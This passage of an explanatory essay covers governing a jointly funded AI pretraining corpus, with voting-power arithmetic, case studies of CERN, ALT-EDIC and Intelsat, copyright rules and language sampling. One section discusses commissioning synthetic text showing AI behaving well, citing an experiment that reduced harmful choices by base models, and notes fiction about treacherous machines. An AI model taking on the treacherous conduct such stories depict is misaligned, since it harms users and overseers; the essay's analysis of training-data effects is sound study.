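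The stewardship organisation signs none of the contracts. The provider and the host agree on terms, such as research use only. The host passes those terms on to the developer, adds any of its own, and forbids the developer to distribute copies. If one of the daughters asks for the article to be removed, the library, which is under the same law as she is, can judge the request. The licence can require the developer to take a fresh copy after a fixed time, so if the library deletes the article, the developer loses it at the next refresh. A model the developer trained last year will still have learned from the article.

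This helps the daughter but causes problems for anyone who wants a fixed release, because two developers who train a month apart would train on different text. Jernite and colleagues accept that removing data conflicts with repeating experiments. A developer drawing on forty hosts could also face forty sets of terms. They propose that the stewardship organisation sort licences into types, with rules for combining them, but they found the legal agreements one of the hardest parts of the work. The design also remains largely untested, since BigScience trained its own model, BLOOM, on one assembled corpus at one French public computing centre.

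### Three ways of spreading it out

The Open Web Index, the pilot for European public crawling, shows that a federation can handle text on a large scale. Fourteen organisations in seven countries built it. OpenWebSearch.EU reported that by August 2026 they had crawled about 39 billion web addresses in 185 languages and turned 1.25 pebibytes (about 1.4 million gigabytes) of raw data into a 45-tebibyte index. Computing centres in several countries share the storage and the crawling.

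Even so, the crawlers need one list of what to fetch. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, runs that list for the project. OpenWebSearch.EU's *OWS.EU Partner in Focus* puts it at 6.68 billion address records, with about 95 million operations a day. Whoever ranks the addresses on such a list has considerable power over the collection, even if the servers are spread across many countries. The index's makers offer it for research only, because they don't think EU law on copyright and web data is clear enough for commercial use. That restriction would be a problem for a shared corpus.

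Biologists have shared data across borders for decades without a common budget. The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) consists of GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. A scientist submits a gene sequence to any of the three, and that database gives it a permanent identifier and maintains the record. The databases exchange new records daily, so their public collections are essentially the same. Each has its own funders. They agree on formats and on free access without restrictions on use, and need to agree on little else.

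Full copies on three continents protect INSDC's records well. If one government stopped paying, the other two databases would still have them. But INSDC takes what scientists submit and doesn't decide how much of the collection should be wheat and how much mosquito. With text, deciding those proportions causes most of the trouble. Countries rich in plants and animals have also argued for years that INSDC's open terms let foreign companies profit from sequences without giving anything back, and a Kenyan broadcaster could make the same complaint about its radio archive.

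Project Tapestry goes furthest, because its partners don't have to share text. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in 2026 to train a common base model across institutions. Each partner trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changed weights, which are the model's internal numbers. The project merges these, sends out the improved model and repeats the cycle. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* calls the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should be able to change strategy and take the model away from a partner who helped build it.

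In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average,

W = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + aₙWₙ,

where each W is one partner's set of weights, each a is that partner's influence on the result, and the a's add up to 1. So the argument about the mixture comes back in another form. Somebody has to choose the a's, and a common method sets them by how much data each partner trained on, which favours whoever has the most text.

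Slow hardware could also leave a poor country with a formal vote but little effect on the model. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, sites in India, Australia and the United States finished the first trials in September 2026. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, got through its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Halving the number of merges, with total training unchanged, made the result about a third worse.

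The best argument for Tapestry is that it lets a model learn from text that a hospital, ministry or Indigenous archive may be unable or unwilling to send abroad. Training locally may be the only way a model will ever learn from that text. But outsiders can't read or search the training data, so a partner could train on nothing but government scripts without the others seeing any of them. Local training doesn't guarantee privacy either, since a model can memorise private text and carry it out in its weights. In the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, named this as one of the hard problems.

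It is also unclear whether national text gives a model national values. In the same trials, extra pretraining on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones, on values and everyday practices, and found the Indian models no closer to Indian culture. This suggests that labelling a model as national doesn't guarantee that it reflects the national culture. But it is weak evidence about models trained on a national collection from the beginning, because some of the Indian models were global models that were given Indian text late in training.

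### Whether one corpus makes models alike

Many people worry most that a single corpus would make models too similar. Suppose a corpus has a one-in-five chance of leaving out customary law on inheritance. With five separate corpora and independent chances, the chance that all five leave it out is about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If every developer uses one shared corpus, the chance that every model misses it is one in five.

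However, Ceron and colleagues found similar political profiles in the datasets they compared, which suggests that real corpora are far from independent. A shared corpus full of radio transcripts and court records that crawlers don't reach could make models less alike than they are now, provided developers add it to their own text and don't all copy one recommended mixture. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

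National collections can also be too uniform, because everything in one language may come through one ministry. Kenya's collection, for example, would not be a reliable guide to what Kenyans think.

 

A founding group would probably do best to combine the two plans. Hosts near the source would keep the originals, and the governing body would assemble a common release from whatever the hosts are allowed to copy. The Tapestry workshop's way of sorting contributions suits this arrangement. Open text can go straight into the release. Text that the consortium may train on but not republish can sit on a secured server. Text that must stay where it is held can contribute only through weights, or only to the owner's own model, so it falls outside the corpus. Every major language should also have at least two independent hosts. For Swahili these might be a university in Nairobi and an archive in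 Dar es Salaam, so that neither government could quietly decide what the Swahili data includes.

### How three existing bodies link money to votes

CERN's 1953 convention gives each member state one vote in the governing Council, regardless of how much it pays. States contribute in proportion to their average national income over three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote, the same as Slovakia. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. The Council can cap any one state's share, and a state that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote.

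CERN's governance has worked for seventy years, but its members disagree mainly about costs and machines, and its Council doesn't vote on whose physics is right. With a text corpus, the larger payers know that the smaller ones might use their votes to decide how the corpus describes the larger ones.

ALT-EDIC, the European states' consortium for language data and language models, is much closer in subject to a jointly funded pretraining corpus. Eleven governments asked for it, and the European Commission set it up in February 2024. It has since grown to 17 member states and eight observers, according to FBK Magazine. In any consortium of this legal type, states hold the majority of votes in the members' assembly, and the founders write their own rules on contributions and voting rights, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*.

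The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024) publishes the "essential elements" of ALT-EDIC's statutes. These limit each member's liability for debts to its own contributions. If the assembly closes the consortium, the members divide what remains in proportion to everything they have paid in, or pass it to another body that carries on the work. The published elements omit the articles on contributions and votes. A shared corpus ought to publish its own rules on both prominently, since people whose language is affected will want to know who can outvote whom.

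A government can evidently send an expert to cast its vote in the assembly. Italy's representative, Fabio Pianesi, comes from a research foundation, and the members made him chair in June 2026, as CNR-ILC's *ALT-EDIC* reports. Sending an expert improves the discussion, but it also makes it harder to distinguish what the state wants from what the specialist thinks.

Intelsat was an intergovernmental satellite organisation from 1964 until it became a private company in 2001. Under its permanent agreement of 1971, members invested in proportion to their use of the satellites and voted in proportion to their investment. No governor on the board, even the largest investor's, could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their investment. States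 also had one vote each in a separate assembly.

| Body | What members pay | How they vote | Limit on the largest payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Share based on national income | One vote per state | Same single vote as everyone else |
| ALT-EDIC | Set in its statutes | Set in its statutes, with states in the majority | Not in the published elements |
| Intelsat (1971) | Share based on use | Weighted by investment | 40 percent cap, and a minimum number of supporters |

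Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and votes, and the other founders 15 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what values to train into the system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but not make them alone.

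Forethought defends the 52 percent as a concession needed to get the United States to take part. The founders of a corpus have less reason to make that concession, because text doesn't depend on one country's companies and chips in the same way. The proposal's plan to give 10 percent of the equity to countries that follow the rules, half of it in equal parts and half by population, would suit them better. A similar reserve would give poor countries a stake in the corpus without having to buy it. Intelsat's practice of tying votes to use would work badly for a corpus, because the heaviest users would be large AI companies and few governments would want to give them the most votes.

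### What a vote is worth

Suppose five countries, A to E, pay 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the budget and have votes in proportion to their payments. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass, A has more than 40 percent of the power.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote decides the result. List every combination of members that could pass a proposal by voting yes. In each one, ask whether the proposal would fail if a particular member changed its vote to no. If so, that member is decisive in that combination. With d for the number of times a member is decisive, A's index is

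β(A) = d(A) / [d(A) + d(B) + d(C) + d(D) + d(E)].

A needs partners with more than 10 percent between them, so it can win with B, with C, or with D and E together. It can't win with D alone, because the two have exactly 50 percent and a win takes more than half. This gives 13 winning combinations that include A, and A is decisive in all of them except the one with all five members, so d(A) is 12. Without A, the other four can win only if they all vote together, and then each of them is decisive. In total, B and C are decisive 4 times each, and D and E twice each. The five counts add up to 24, so A has half of the voting power.

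B pays 10 points more than C but has no more voting power. Either can form a majority with A, and without A, either needs everyone else to win.

Other rules give quite different results with the same payments:

| Rule | A (40) | B (25) | C (15) | D (10) | E (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by payment, more than half | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Votes by payment, two-thirds | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
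| One vote each, simple majority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| More than half of the payments and at least three members | 38.5% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

A two-thirds rule gives A a veto, because the other four have only 60 percent of the votes between them. A's index still falls, because A also finds it harder to pass its own proposals, so the rule can look like protection against A. Founders who care about vetoes should therefore check for them separately, since an index that combines the power to pass with the power to block can hide a veto.

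If each government has one vote, C, D and E can together control the corpus's contents, even though A and B pay 65 percent of the cost. A and B would probably not stay long.

The last rule, a double majority, seems the best of the four. The EU's Council uses a version of it that counts states and population. A can pass a proposal with any two partners, and the other four together can pass one without A. A's share of the voting power is close to its share of the funding, and D and E have enough power to make their votes worth seeking.

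The index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, but governments do not vote that way. If D and E depend on A for aid and always vote with it, the three have 60 percent of the payments and three of the five members, so they meet both parts of the double majority and can decide every vote. The index also leaves out who writes the proposals. Whoever drafts the corpus's data mixture for the members to vote on may have more influence than any member.

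### Earmarked gifts and lost funders

Members may also offer money for a purpose of their own, as donors do at the World Health Organization. By the early 2020s, membership dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors had tied most of the rest to particular programmes. Members still voted on priorities, but donors decided where much of the money went. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps.

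A corpus has a partial defence, because paying for text and setting its weight are separate decisions. In the earlier example, the model trained on each of its 5 billion Swahili tokens about ten times. A gift of another 5 billion could leave the Swahili share unchanged. The model would then train on each text about five times, which is probably an improvement.

However, the new text would then make up half of the model's Swahili training data, so a donor could fill that half with 5 billion tokens of government news without changing the mixture. The governing body should therefore let donors choose a language or a subject but not the sources, and should limit how much of any language can come from one donor's gifts. CERN's convention offers a tidier arrangement for larger sums, in which groups of members can run additional programmes at their own cost, within the organisation's rules.

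Losing a large funder does more damage than receiving an unwelcome gift. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, in 2011 after the members admitted Palestine, and the agency lost more than a fifth of its regular budget. Japan later withheld its dues over an archive listing. The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth as the United States, its largest state funder, prepared to leave. Governments do withdraw funding over decisions they dislike, and running a shared corpus will involve many such decisions.

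If A left the group of five, the budget would fall from 100 to 60. To keep it at 100, the remaining members would each have to pay two-thirds more, so E's contribution would rise from 10 to 16.7. B would then pay 41.7 percent of the total, and its voting power under a weighted simple majority would rise from 16.7 to 50 percent. B would replace A as the dominant funder without anyone having voted for the change.

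Some of this damage is avoidable. A CERN member that gives notice stays until the end of the following financial year, so the others have at least a year to adjust. A reserve of 40 percent of the annual budget would cover A's share for another year. Capping each member's share at 25 percent would also help, but the other four members would have to make up the 15 percentage points that A no longer paid, which would be much easier to spread across twenty members.

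The EU paid €8.5 million for the Open Web Index project, which, according to OpenWebSearch.EU's *42 months in the making*, officially ended on 28 February 2026. Most of the partners have kept the index going, and LUMI AI Factory, a computing service based in Finland, has started offering the data to its users. In July they asked the European Commission for permanent base funding. An index can run for a while on its partners' own budgets, but if the crawling stops, the data is out of date within months.

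Dividing assets by past contributions, as ALT-EDIC would, makes sense for servers and bank balances but not for a corpus, because every member can have a full copy. The members need to decide whether a country that leaves can withdraw the text it contributed. They should make permission to use published releases permanent, except where privacy or copyright law requires deletions, and keep full copies in at least three countries. Otherwise, a member could threaten to remove a whole language whenever it lost a vote.

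### Who should decide what

Voting rules matter less if governments vote on fewer things. Members should decide whatever needs public money or political authority: the budget, new members, expert appointments, and broad aims such as a minimum share for each member's official languages. The double majority suits the budget. For the broad aims, it would be fairer to give each member one vote and require four of the five to agree, because a country shouldn't get a larger share of the mixture by paying more. Members shouldn't vote on individual documents, because five governments voting on an account of a massacre would most likely choose the version that embarrasses the fewest of them.

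An expert committee should set the mixture, filters and thresholds within those aims. It would need linguists, archivists, engineers and people who read the languages concerned. If it raised the language threshold for Swahili, for example, it would have to publish its reason and an estimate of what the corpus would lose. Members could send a decision back once, with reasons, but not rewrite it. The experts should serve a single fixed term so that none of them has to please a government to be reappointed.

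Data hosts should handle licences, local law and requests for removal, as Jernite and colleagues propose. Their design also lets a host decline data it doesn't want. This is reasonable for a university library, but it could amount to censorship if the host answers to a ministry. A data provider that one host turns away should be able to go to another, and hosts should publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

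Affected communities should control the material they hold, such as recordings of elders or religious texts, including whether it enters the corpus at all. Jernite and colleagues note that Wikimedia's open licences can conflict with the wishes of Indigenous communities who fear that others will exploit their knowledge. Communities should also help judge the filters, because developers often treat dialect and slang as noise. They shouldn't have a veto over what other people write about them, because they could use it to exclude critical histories.

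It can be hard to say who speaks for a community. An elected council can speak for a small nation, but Swahili has many millions of speakers across several countries and no such council. Advocacy groups can represent some of these speakers, though they are not elected. The founders will make mistakes in deciding who represents whom, and Jernite and colleagues warn that whoever writes the first standards tends to protect their own interests. One remedy is to have the rules on community representation expire after five years unless the members, including communities that have joined in the meantime, vote to renew them.

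## Choosing what goes in

A committee with the power to choose text still needs a fair way to choose it, because some places will offer more than it can read and others will offer none. BigScience faced both problems when it built ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train its BLOOM model, and its members documented how they chose the text.

### How BigScience found its text

The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers to work on them. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that language communities then advised them to widen Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing of its text. The final corpus covers 46 human languages and 13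 programming languages.

Under this rule, each added language has people who can tell good text from bad. Software that sorts web pages by language makes many mistakes in smaller languages, and a team that doesn't speak them won't notice those mistakes. But the rule also favours languages whose speakers have heard of the project and have time to spare. ROOTS includes Basque and Catalan but no German, Russian or Japanese.

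Participants nominated sources through an online form, often at public events that BigScience ran with regional groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They also proposed 456 websites, many chosen to represent places that a general crawl covers badly. The team took those sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive. Sources that people had picked and documented make up 62 percent of ROOTS.

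The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a dataset drawn from a general web crawl. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that they included it because they were about a third short of the text their computing budget called for, and because they wanted a model they could compare with earlier ones, which had relied heavily on crawls. They concede that using a crawl fits poorly with their commitment to consent, because it is nearly impossible to identify the people who wrote the pages and ask them.

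The corpus included crawled text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had set the filters, and Swahili wasn't one of them. This kept out bad Swahili pages along with any good ones. The corpus ended up with 236 megabytes of Swahili, about 0.015 percent of the total.

The nominations were also uneven. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022) report in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* that only 41 people submitted entries at the events. By mid-December 2021 the catalogue had 192 entries. Nine covered Swahili, and just one listed a custodian (the person or organisation that holds the text) in Kenya. Thirty-seven percent of the entries had no recorded licence information.

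### Taking one source through the process

Suppose a Kenyan radio station has 4,000 hours of recordings from a Swahili phone-in programme in which callers argue about land, marriage and inheritance. At about 9,000 words an hour, transcripts would come to 36 million words, or roughly 70 million tokens. That is 1.4 percent of the 5 billion Swahili tokens in the earlier example, and hardly any of the programme's content is on the open web.

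Anyone should be able to nominate the programme, including listeners, universities and the station itself. BigScience's form drew on a list of almost 40 items, and participants had trouble finding the answers. A shorter form could ask what the material is, who holds it and what connection the nominator has to it, and leave the rest to paid staff. The staff should also look for sources themselves, since otherwise most nominations will come from people who already know how the system works.

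A lawyer then works out who can give permission. The station may own the recordings, but other people own the songs between the calls, and the callers have privacy rights. A licence printed next to a text isn't enough, because people often repost work they don't own and attach an open licence to it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1*, and accept a source only if they are confident that the copyright holder supplied the licence. On privacy, BigScience's form told nominators to assume that a source contained personal information unless they had a very good reason to think otherwise, which is the right default for a phone-in.

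Next, at least three fluent readers, not all from the same country, read a random sample of the transcripts. They check that the speech recognition software has produced real Swahili, that the programme matches the nominator's description, and that the presenters aren't reading government scripts. They shouldn't score the callers' opinions. If 1 percent of the transcripts contain scripted material, a sample of 200 has a 13 percent chance of missing all of it (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If 5 percent do, the chance is about 1 in 28,000. Readers won't recognise every script, so staff should also run the kind of text matching that Waight and colleagues used on Chinese news.

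Staff then write a record of origin that stays attached to every transcript and gives the station, its owner, the date, the licence, the nominator and the software that produced the text. BigScience kept its sources separate until the final stages of processing so that it could trace documents back and treat each source according to its own terms. Ownership should have its own entry so that developers can find everything that came from a state-owned station, even if its phone-ins are excellent.

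The expert committee can now accept the transcripts for the release, keep them on a secured server, ask for changes such as removing callers' names, or refuse them. It should decide by criteria it has already published, chiefly what the source adds to the corpus and how sound its rights and records are. It then publishes every decision with its reasons, so that a rejected nominator knows what to fix. A station that annoys its government may not want its name on a public list, so the committee should be able to withhold the name for a time but still publish the reasons.

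If each source took five working days to check, eleven people would need a year to check 500 sources, about as many as ROOTS has. A body funded by several states could afford that, but it couldn't check every site in a web crawl this way. For crawled text, the committee would have to approve general rules and check only the largest sites by hand. Kandpal and colleagues hand-checked the 1,000 largest domains in the crawled part of their dataset.

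### What a copyright rule lets in

A cautious founding group might skip most of this by accepting only text whose copyright has expired or whose owner has released it under an open licence. Two large datasets follow this rule.

Common Corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as part of the Current AI initiative and as groundwork for ALT-EDIC's services, so two of the most likely founders of a shared corpus are already connected to this approach. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues built from 30 sources, is about the same size in bytes but mostly in English.

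| | ROOTS | Common Corpus | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| How text got in | Nomination by participants, plus a filtered web crawl | Open licence or expired copyright | Open licence or expired copyright, with stricter checks on who granted the licence |
| Size | 1.6 terabytes | 7.4 terabytes | 7.6 terabytes |
| Typical contents | Websites, existing language datasets, crawled pages | Old books and newspapers, official documents, science, code | Code, patents, science, official documents, old books |
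| Languages | 46 | Many, mostly European | Mainly English |

More than half of Common Corpus is in the public domain, so nobody holds copyright in it. The largest part, 886 billion tokens, is books and newspapers from libraries and archives. Government, legal and financial documents add 407 billion, almost half of them from the US patent office.

The mix of languages in Common Corpus follows from the same rule. Latin has 36 billion tokens, against 2.7 billion for Arabic, 2.2 billion for Chinese and 0.46 billion for Hindi, about the same as Yiddish. Swahili isn't among the top 50. Latin has so many because its writers died long ago and European libraries have scanned their books. Langlais and colleagues took most of their cultural material from institutions in the United States and the EU, and for several languages they kept only titles from before 1884 to be sure the copyright had expired.

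A rule that admits only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed also determines whose opinions a model is trained on. The English-language books about Kenyan land that are old enough to be out of copyright are mostly by colonial officials, missionaries and settlers. The rule excludes what a Kenyan woman writes about inheritance today unless she or her publisher, whichever holds the copyright, has chosen an open licence. Langlais and colleagues use a classifier to filter racist, sexist and violent passages out of the old texts, which removes some of the insults but can't add what people later wrote in reply.

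The rule also gives governments an advantage. American federal documents are free of copyright, and other governments publish a great deal under open licences, while a newspaper that contradicts a government usually reserves its rights. A government that wanted more influence over the corpus could release its news agency's whole archive under an open licence, and that archive would pass the rights check more easily than almost any independent newspaper's.

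Openly licensed datasets may lack material about everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on other openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus, and did well on scientific knowledge. But it did much worse on tests of everyday common sense than models trained on ordinary web text. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile lacks relevant material, noting that it has few personal blogs or tutorials and little about hobbies and sport. These tests measure ability rather than values, but a dataset with little writing about ordinary life also contains little of how people argue about it.

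Even the two teams disagree about what counts as open. Common Corpus includes 192 billion tokens from papers found through OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific work, while Kandpal and colleagues reject OpenAlex because its licence information is unreliable.

A shared corpus could start with this kind of text, but the governing body would also need text that somebody owns. Langlais and colleagues say that their 2 trillion tokens are only enough for small models, and companies now train on 14 to 36 trillion.

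### Exceptions, payment and consent

The cheapest way to get copyrighted text is to rely on a legal exception. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a text may copy it for automated analysis without finding the author or paying, unless the owner has opted out. Research organisations may do so even if the owner objects.

But the people who opt out aren't a random sample. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, a popular English web dataset, and that the best sources were affected more than the rest. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to opt out and a state news agency that wants readers has none, so a corpus built on opt-outs will probably lean towards organisations that pay to be heard. The choice also belongs to whoever runs the website, so the people arguing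 in the comments under the Kenyan land story would have no say.

Payment can bring in material that cannot be obtained under any exception because the owner has to hand it over. Mozilla Data Collective, a British social enterprise, runs a marketplace for datasets. Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported in May that more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets there, in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. Suppliers set the price, can approve or refuse each request, and keep the whole fee. The buyer pays the platform a further 5 percent. Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*.

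Some suppliers want more control than an open licence gives them. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* contrasts the marketplace with Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, which anyone can use for free. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the marketplace's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, sees it as a way to connect developers with communities that the mainstream data market has overlooked, and not necessarily as a rival to the large data brokers.

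A shared release is hard to license in such a market. Suppose the radio station charges each developer $20,000, and twenty developers might buy. If the governing body wants one licence that lets everybody use the transcripts, the station will ask for closer to $400,000. The station also loses the right to turn down a buyer it dislikes. And once people know that someone is paying for Swahili text, some will generate it with a chatbot and sell it, so the fluent readers would be needed even more.

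Community consent rests on the idea that a people can have rights over a text that none of its members owns. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are meant to give Indigenous peoples a say over data about their members, lands and cultures, whoever holds the copyright. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, takes a similar approach, licensing its speech recordings only for projects that benefit Māori.

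Under the CARE principles, a community keeps its authority over its data after copyright expires. Copyright law doesn't protect that authority. Common Corpus, for example, includes 12.6 billion tokens of old newspapers from New Zealand and the Pacific, some of them in Māori. The national library made them available and their copyright has expired, so they pass the copyright test without anyone having to ask a Māori organisation.

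Getting consent is slow, and a community may refuse, or agree only to uses that an open release can't guarantee. In that case the text belongs on a secured server or outside the corpus. Whoever asks for consent must explain that text can't be withdrawn from a model already trained on it.

The governing body will need all of these methods. It should rely on copyright exceptions for general web text and pay archives and broadcasters for their material. Most of that money should go towards languages with little free text. For sacred, ceremonial or Indigenous material, the governing body should ask for consent even when the law doesn't require it.

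### Where national laws differ

No single copyright rule would work in every member country. Japan lets anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and owners have no general right to opt out. Singapore's 2021 law also allows commercial analysis and overrides contracts that forbid it. Britain's 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research. American courts judge each case under fair use, a flexible doctrine that many other countries lack. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for a compulsory royalty, without giving authors the right to refuse.

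Copyright also lasts for different periods in different countries. A Kenyan novel from 1960 whose author died in 1975 came out of copyright in Kenya at the start of 2026, 50 years after the death. In the United States it stays protected until the end of 2055, 95 years after publication.

Distribution is probably a bigger obstacle than training. Most copyright exceptions let someone copy text to analyse it, but don't clearly let them give copies to everyone else, which is the purpose of a release. After considering licences, privacy and its agreements with custodians, BigScience could offer direct access to only 223 of the 498 components of its ROOTS corpus. It had asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, but permission to train a model doesn't necessarily include permission to distribute the articles.

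Keeping full copies in three countries protects the corpus if a member leaves, but it makes selection harder because every text must then be lawful to hold in all three. The practical solution is to have a common release containing only what every host country allows, and to keep further text on secured servers in the countries that permit more. The record of origin would need to list the countries where each document may be copied. Developers in different countries would then train on slightly different text, and the governing body should publish the differences so that nobody mistakes them for editorial choices.

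### Text written to shape models

The governing body may want to pay for new text on subjects where there is little to collect. It could fill a gap by commissioning twenty Kenyan writers to say what they think about daughters inheriting land, but commissioning them to argue that daughters should inherit would be an attempt to choose the model's answer. Accounts of AI systems behaving well also promote a chosen answer, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues these accounts cut the share of harmful choices made by base models from 45 to 9 percent.

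The process that produced those documents was almost entirely automatic. A language model read articles and other material about AI safety and wrote questions about difficult situations. For each of 2,671 questions, other models then wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI takes the approved action, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. That makes about 7.5 million documents, far more than any committee could read. A committee could instead read the 2,671 situations and argue about the approved action in each, since those choices are the political decisions.

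One reason to commission text that shows AI behaving well is that the corpus already contains a century of fiction about treacherous machines. No one voted on whether models should learn from those stories, and they will still influence models if the governing body adds nothing. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering, so the governing body wouldn't have to censor anything. States can also agree more easily on how AI should behave than on inheritance.

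Critics would call these documents propaganda, and they would be partly right. The documents include imitation news articles and research papers about events that never happened, and they repeat one message in thousands of forms. Waight and colleagues found that state-coordinated media works in much the same way. The people who later use the model never agreed to this. Including the documents also sets a precedent, and a member that claims a disputed island will ask for a few million documents supporting its claim too.

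Agreement on AI conduct may be thinner than it looks, too. Suppose a ministry tells an AI to work out which officials have been talking to journalists. Some members would say that a well-behaved AI obeys the people responsible for it, and others that it refuses. If the committee settles on vague wording, whichever model writes the documents will make the decision. That model may also pass on its own politics, as Liu and colleagues found even with school mathematics problems. (Kandpal and colleagues leave out machine-written text altogether, but for a legal reason. Nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that others may freely license.)

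The governing body could answer part of the charge of propaganda by publishing who wrote each commissioned document and why, since propaganda usually depends on hiding both. Every commissioned document should carry a label in its record of origin, which developers and researchers can read. But the label doesn't help someone talking to a chatbot built on the corpus, and it isn't in the text the model is trained on. A sentence at the top of each document stating that the events are invented would be more honest and would make the model less likely to learn false facts. It might also weaken the documents' effect on the model, given how poorly fiction worked in the experiment. Someone should test this before the governing body commissions anything large.

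A ceiling on the amount gives less protection than it seems to. The 500 million tokens that gave the late-stage versions most of the benefit are only 0.005 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, so a limit of 1 percent would allow 200 times as much. If the members want a ceiling, they should set it near the smallest amount that works, and count the documents written for each situation as well as the total.

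Putting the text in a separate file is the best of these safeguards. The ordinary release would contain no commissioned text of this kind, and developers who wanted it would add the file in midtraining. Researchers could train a model with the file and another without it to measure the file's effect. The members should restrict the file to how AI systems conduct themselves, require the same four votes out of five as for other broad aims, and publish every situation with its approved action, along with the instructions given to the writing models. Some developers will leave the file out, probably including those whose models need it most. The governing body should accept that loss, because keeping the file optional lets members who object to it still use and pay for the rest of the corpus.

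## Setting the balance between languages and viewpoints

Once the committee has chosen the text, it has to decide how often each part should appear in training. A corpus can include thousands of Swahili court reports and phone-in transcripts and still teach a model little Swahili if they make up one token in every two thousand. The balance then favours the people who wrote the rest of the corpus, even though nobody has excluded anything.

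### The usual formula

Negotiating a separate share for each of two hundred languages would take years. Developers commonly start from the amount of text in each language and shrink the differences with a single number. If language i has nᵢ tokens, its share of the training run is

wᵢ = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ),

where k is the number of languages and a is between 0 and 1. When a is 1, each language keeps the share it has in the corpus. When a is 0, all languages get the same share. (Papers often report a "temperature", which is 1/a.)

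Take three languages with 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, and a training run of 1,000 billion:

| a | Share of the largest | Share of the middle one | Share of the smallest | Passes over the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

With a = 0.3, the model trains on each document in the smallest language about 15 times and never trains on more than a third of the text in the largest.

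Some flattening of language shares is hard to avoid. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a training set for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including English. Sampling by word count would have made it 94.3 percent English. Researchers often set the flattening exponent, a, at about 0.3, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that value. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 doubles the smallest language's share and reduces the largest's by about 14 percentage points, so choosing a is a political decision.

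The unit used for n also matters. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may need twice as many tokens per word in one language as in another, so equal token shares can contain unequal amounts of writing. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, training the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each language greatly reduced the tokens per word for small languages such as Basque, with only a slight increase for English and Spanish. A governing body that publishes shares should give them in words as well as tokens.

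### How far a small language will stretch

Repeating the same text in training may stop helping after about fifteen passes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on mixtures of one scarce source and one plentiful one. In most of the experiments they report, the scarce source was German, limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the plentiful one was English. Repeating the German text at first improved the models' predictions of unseen German, but with too many passes the models memorised the text and their predictions got worse.

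The best number of passes reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual advice of about four for a model trained on a single repeated source. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady supply of fresh English, and they found the same pattern with French and Swahili.

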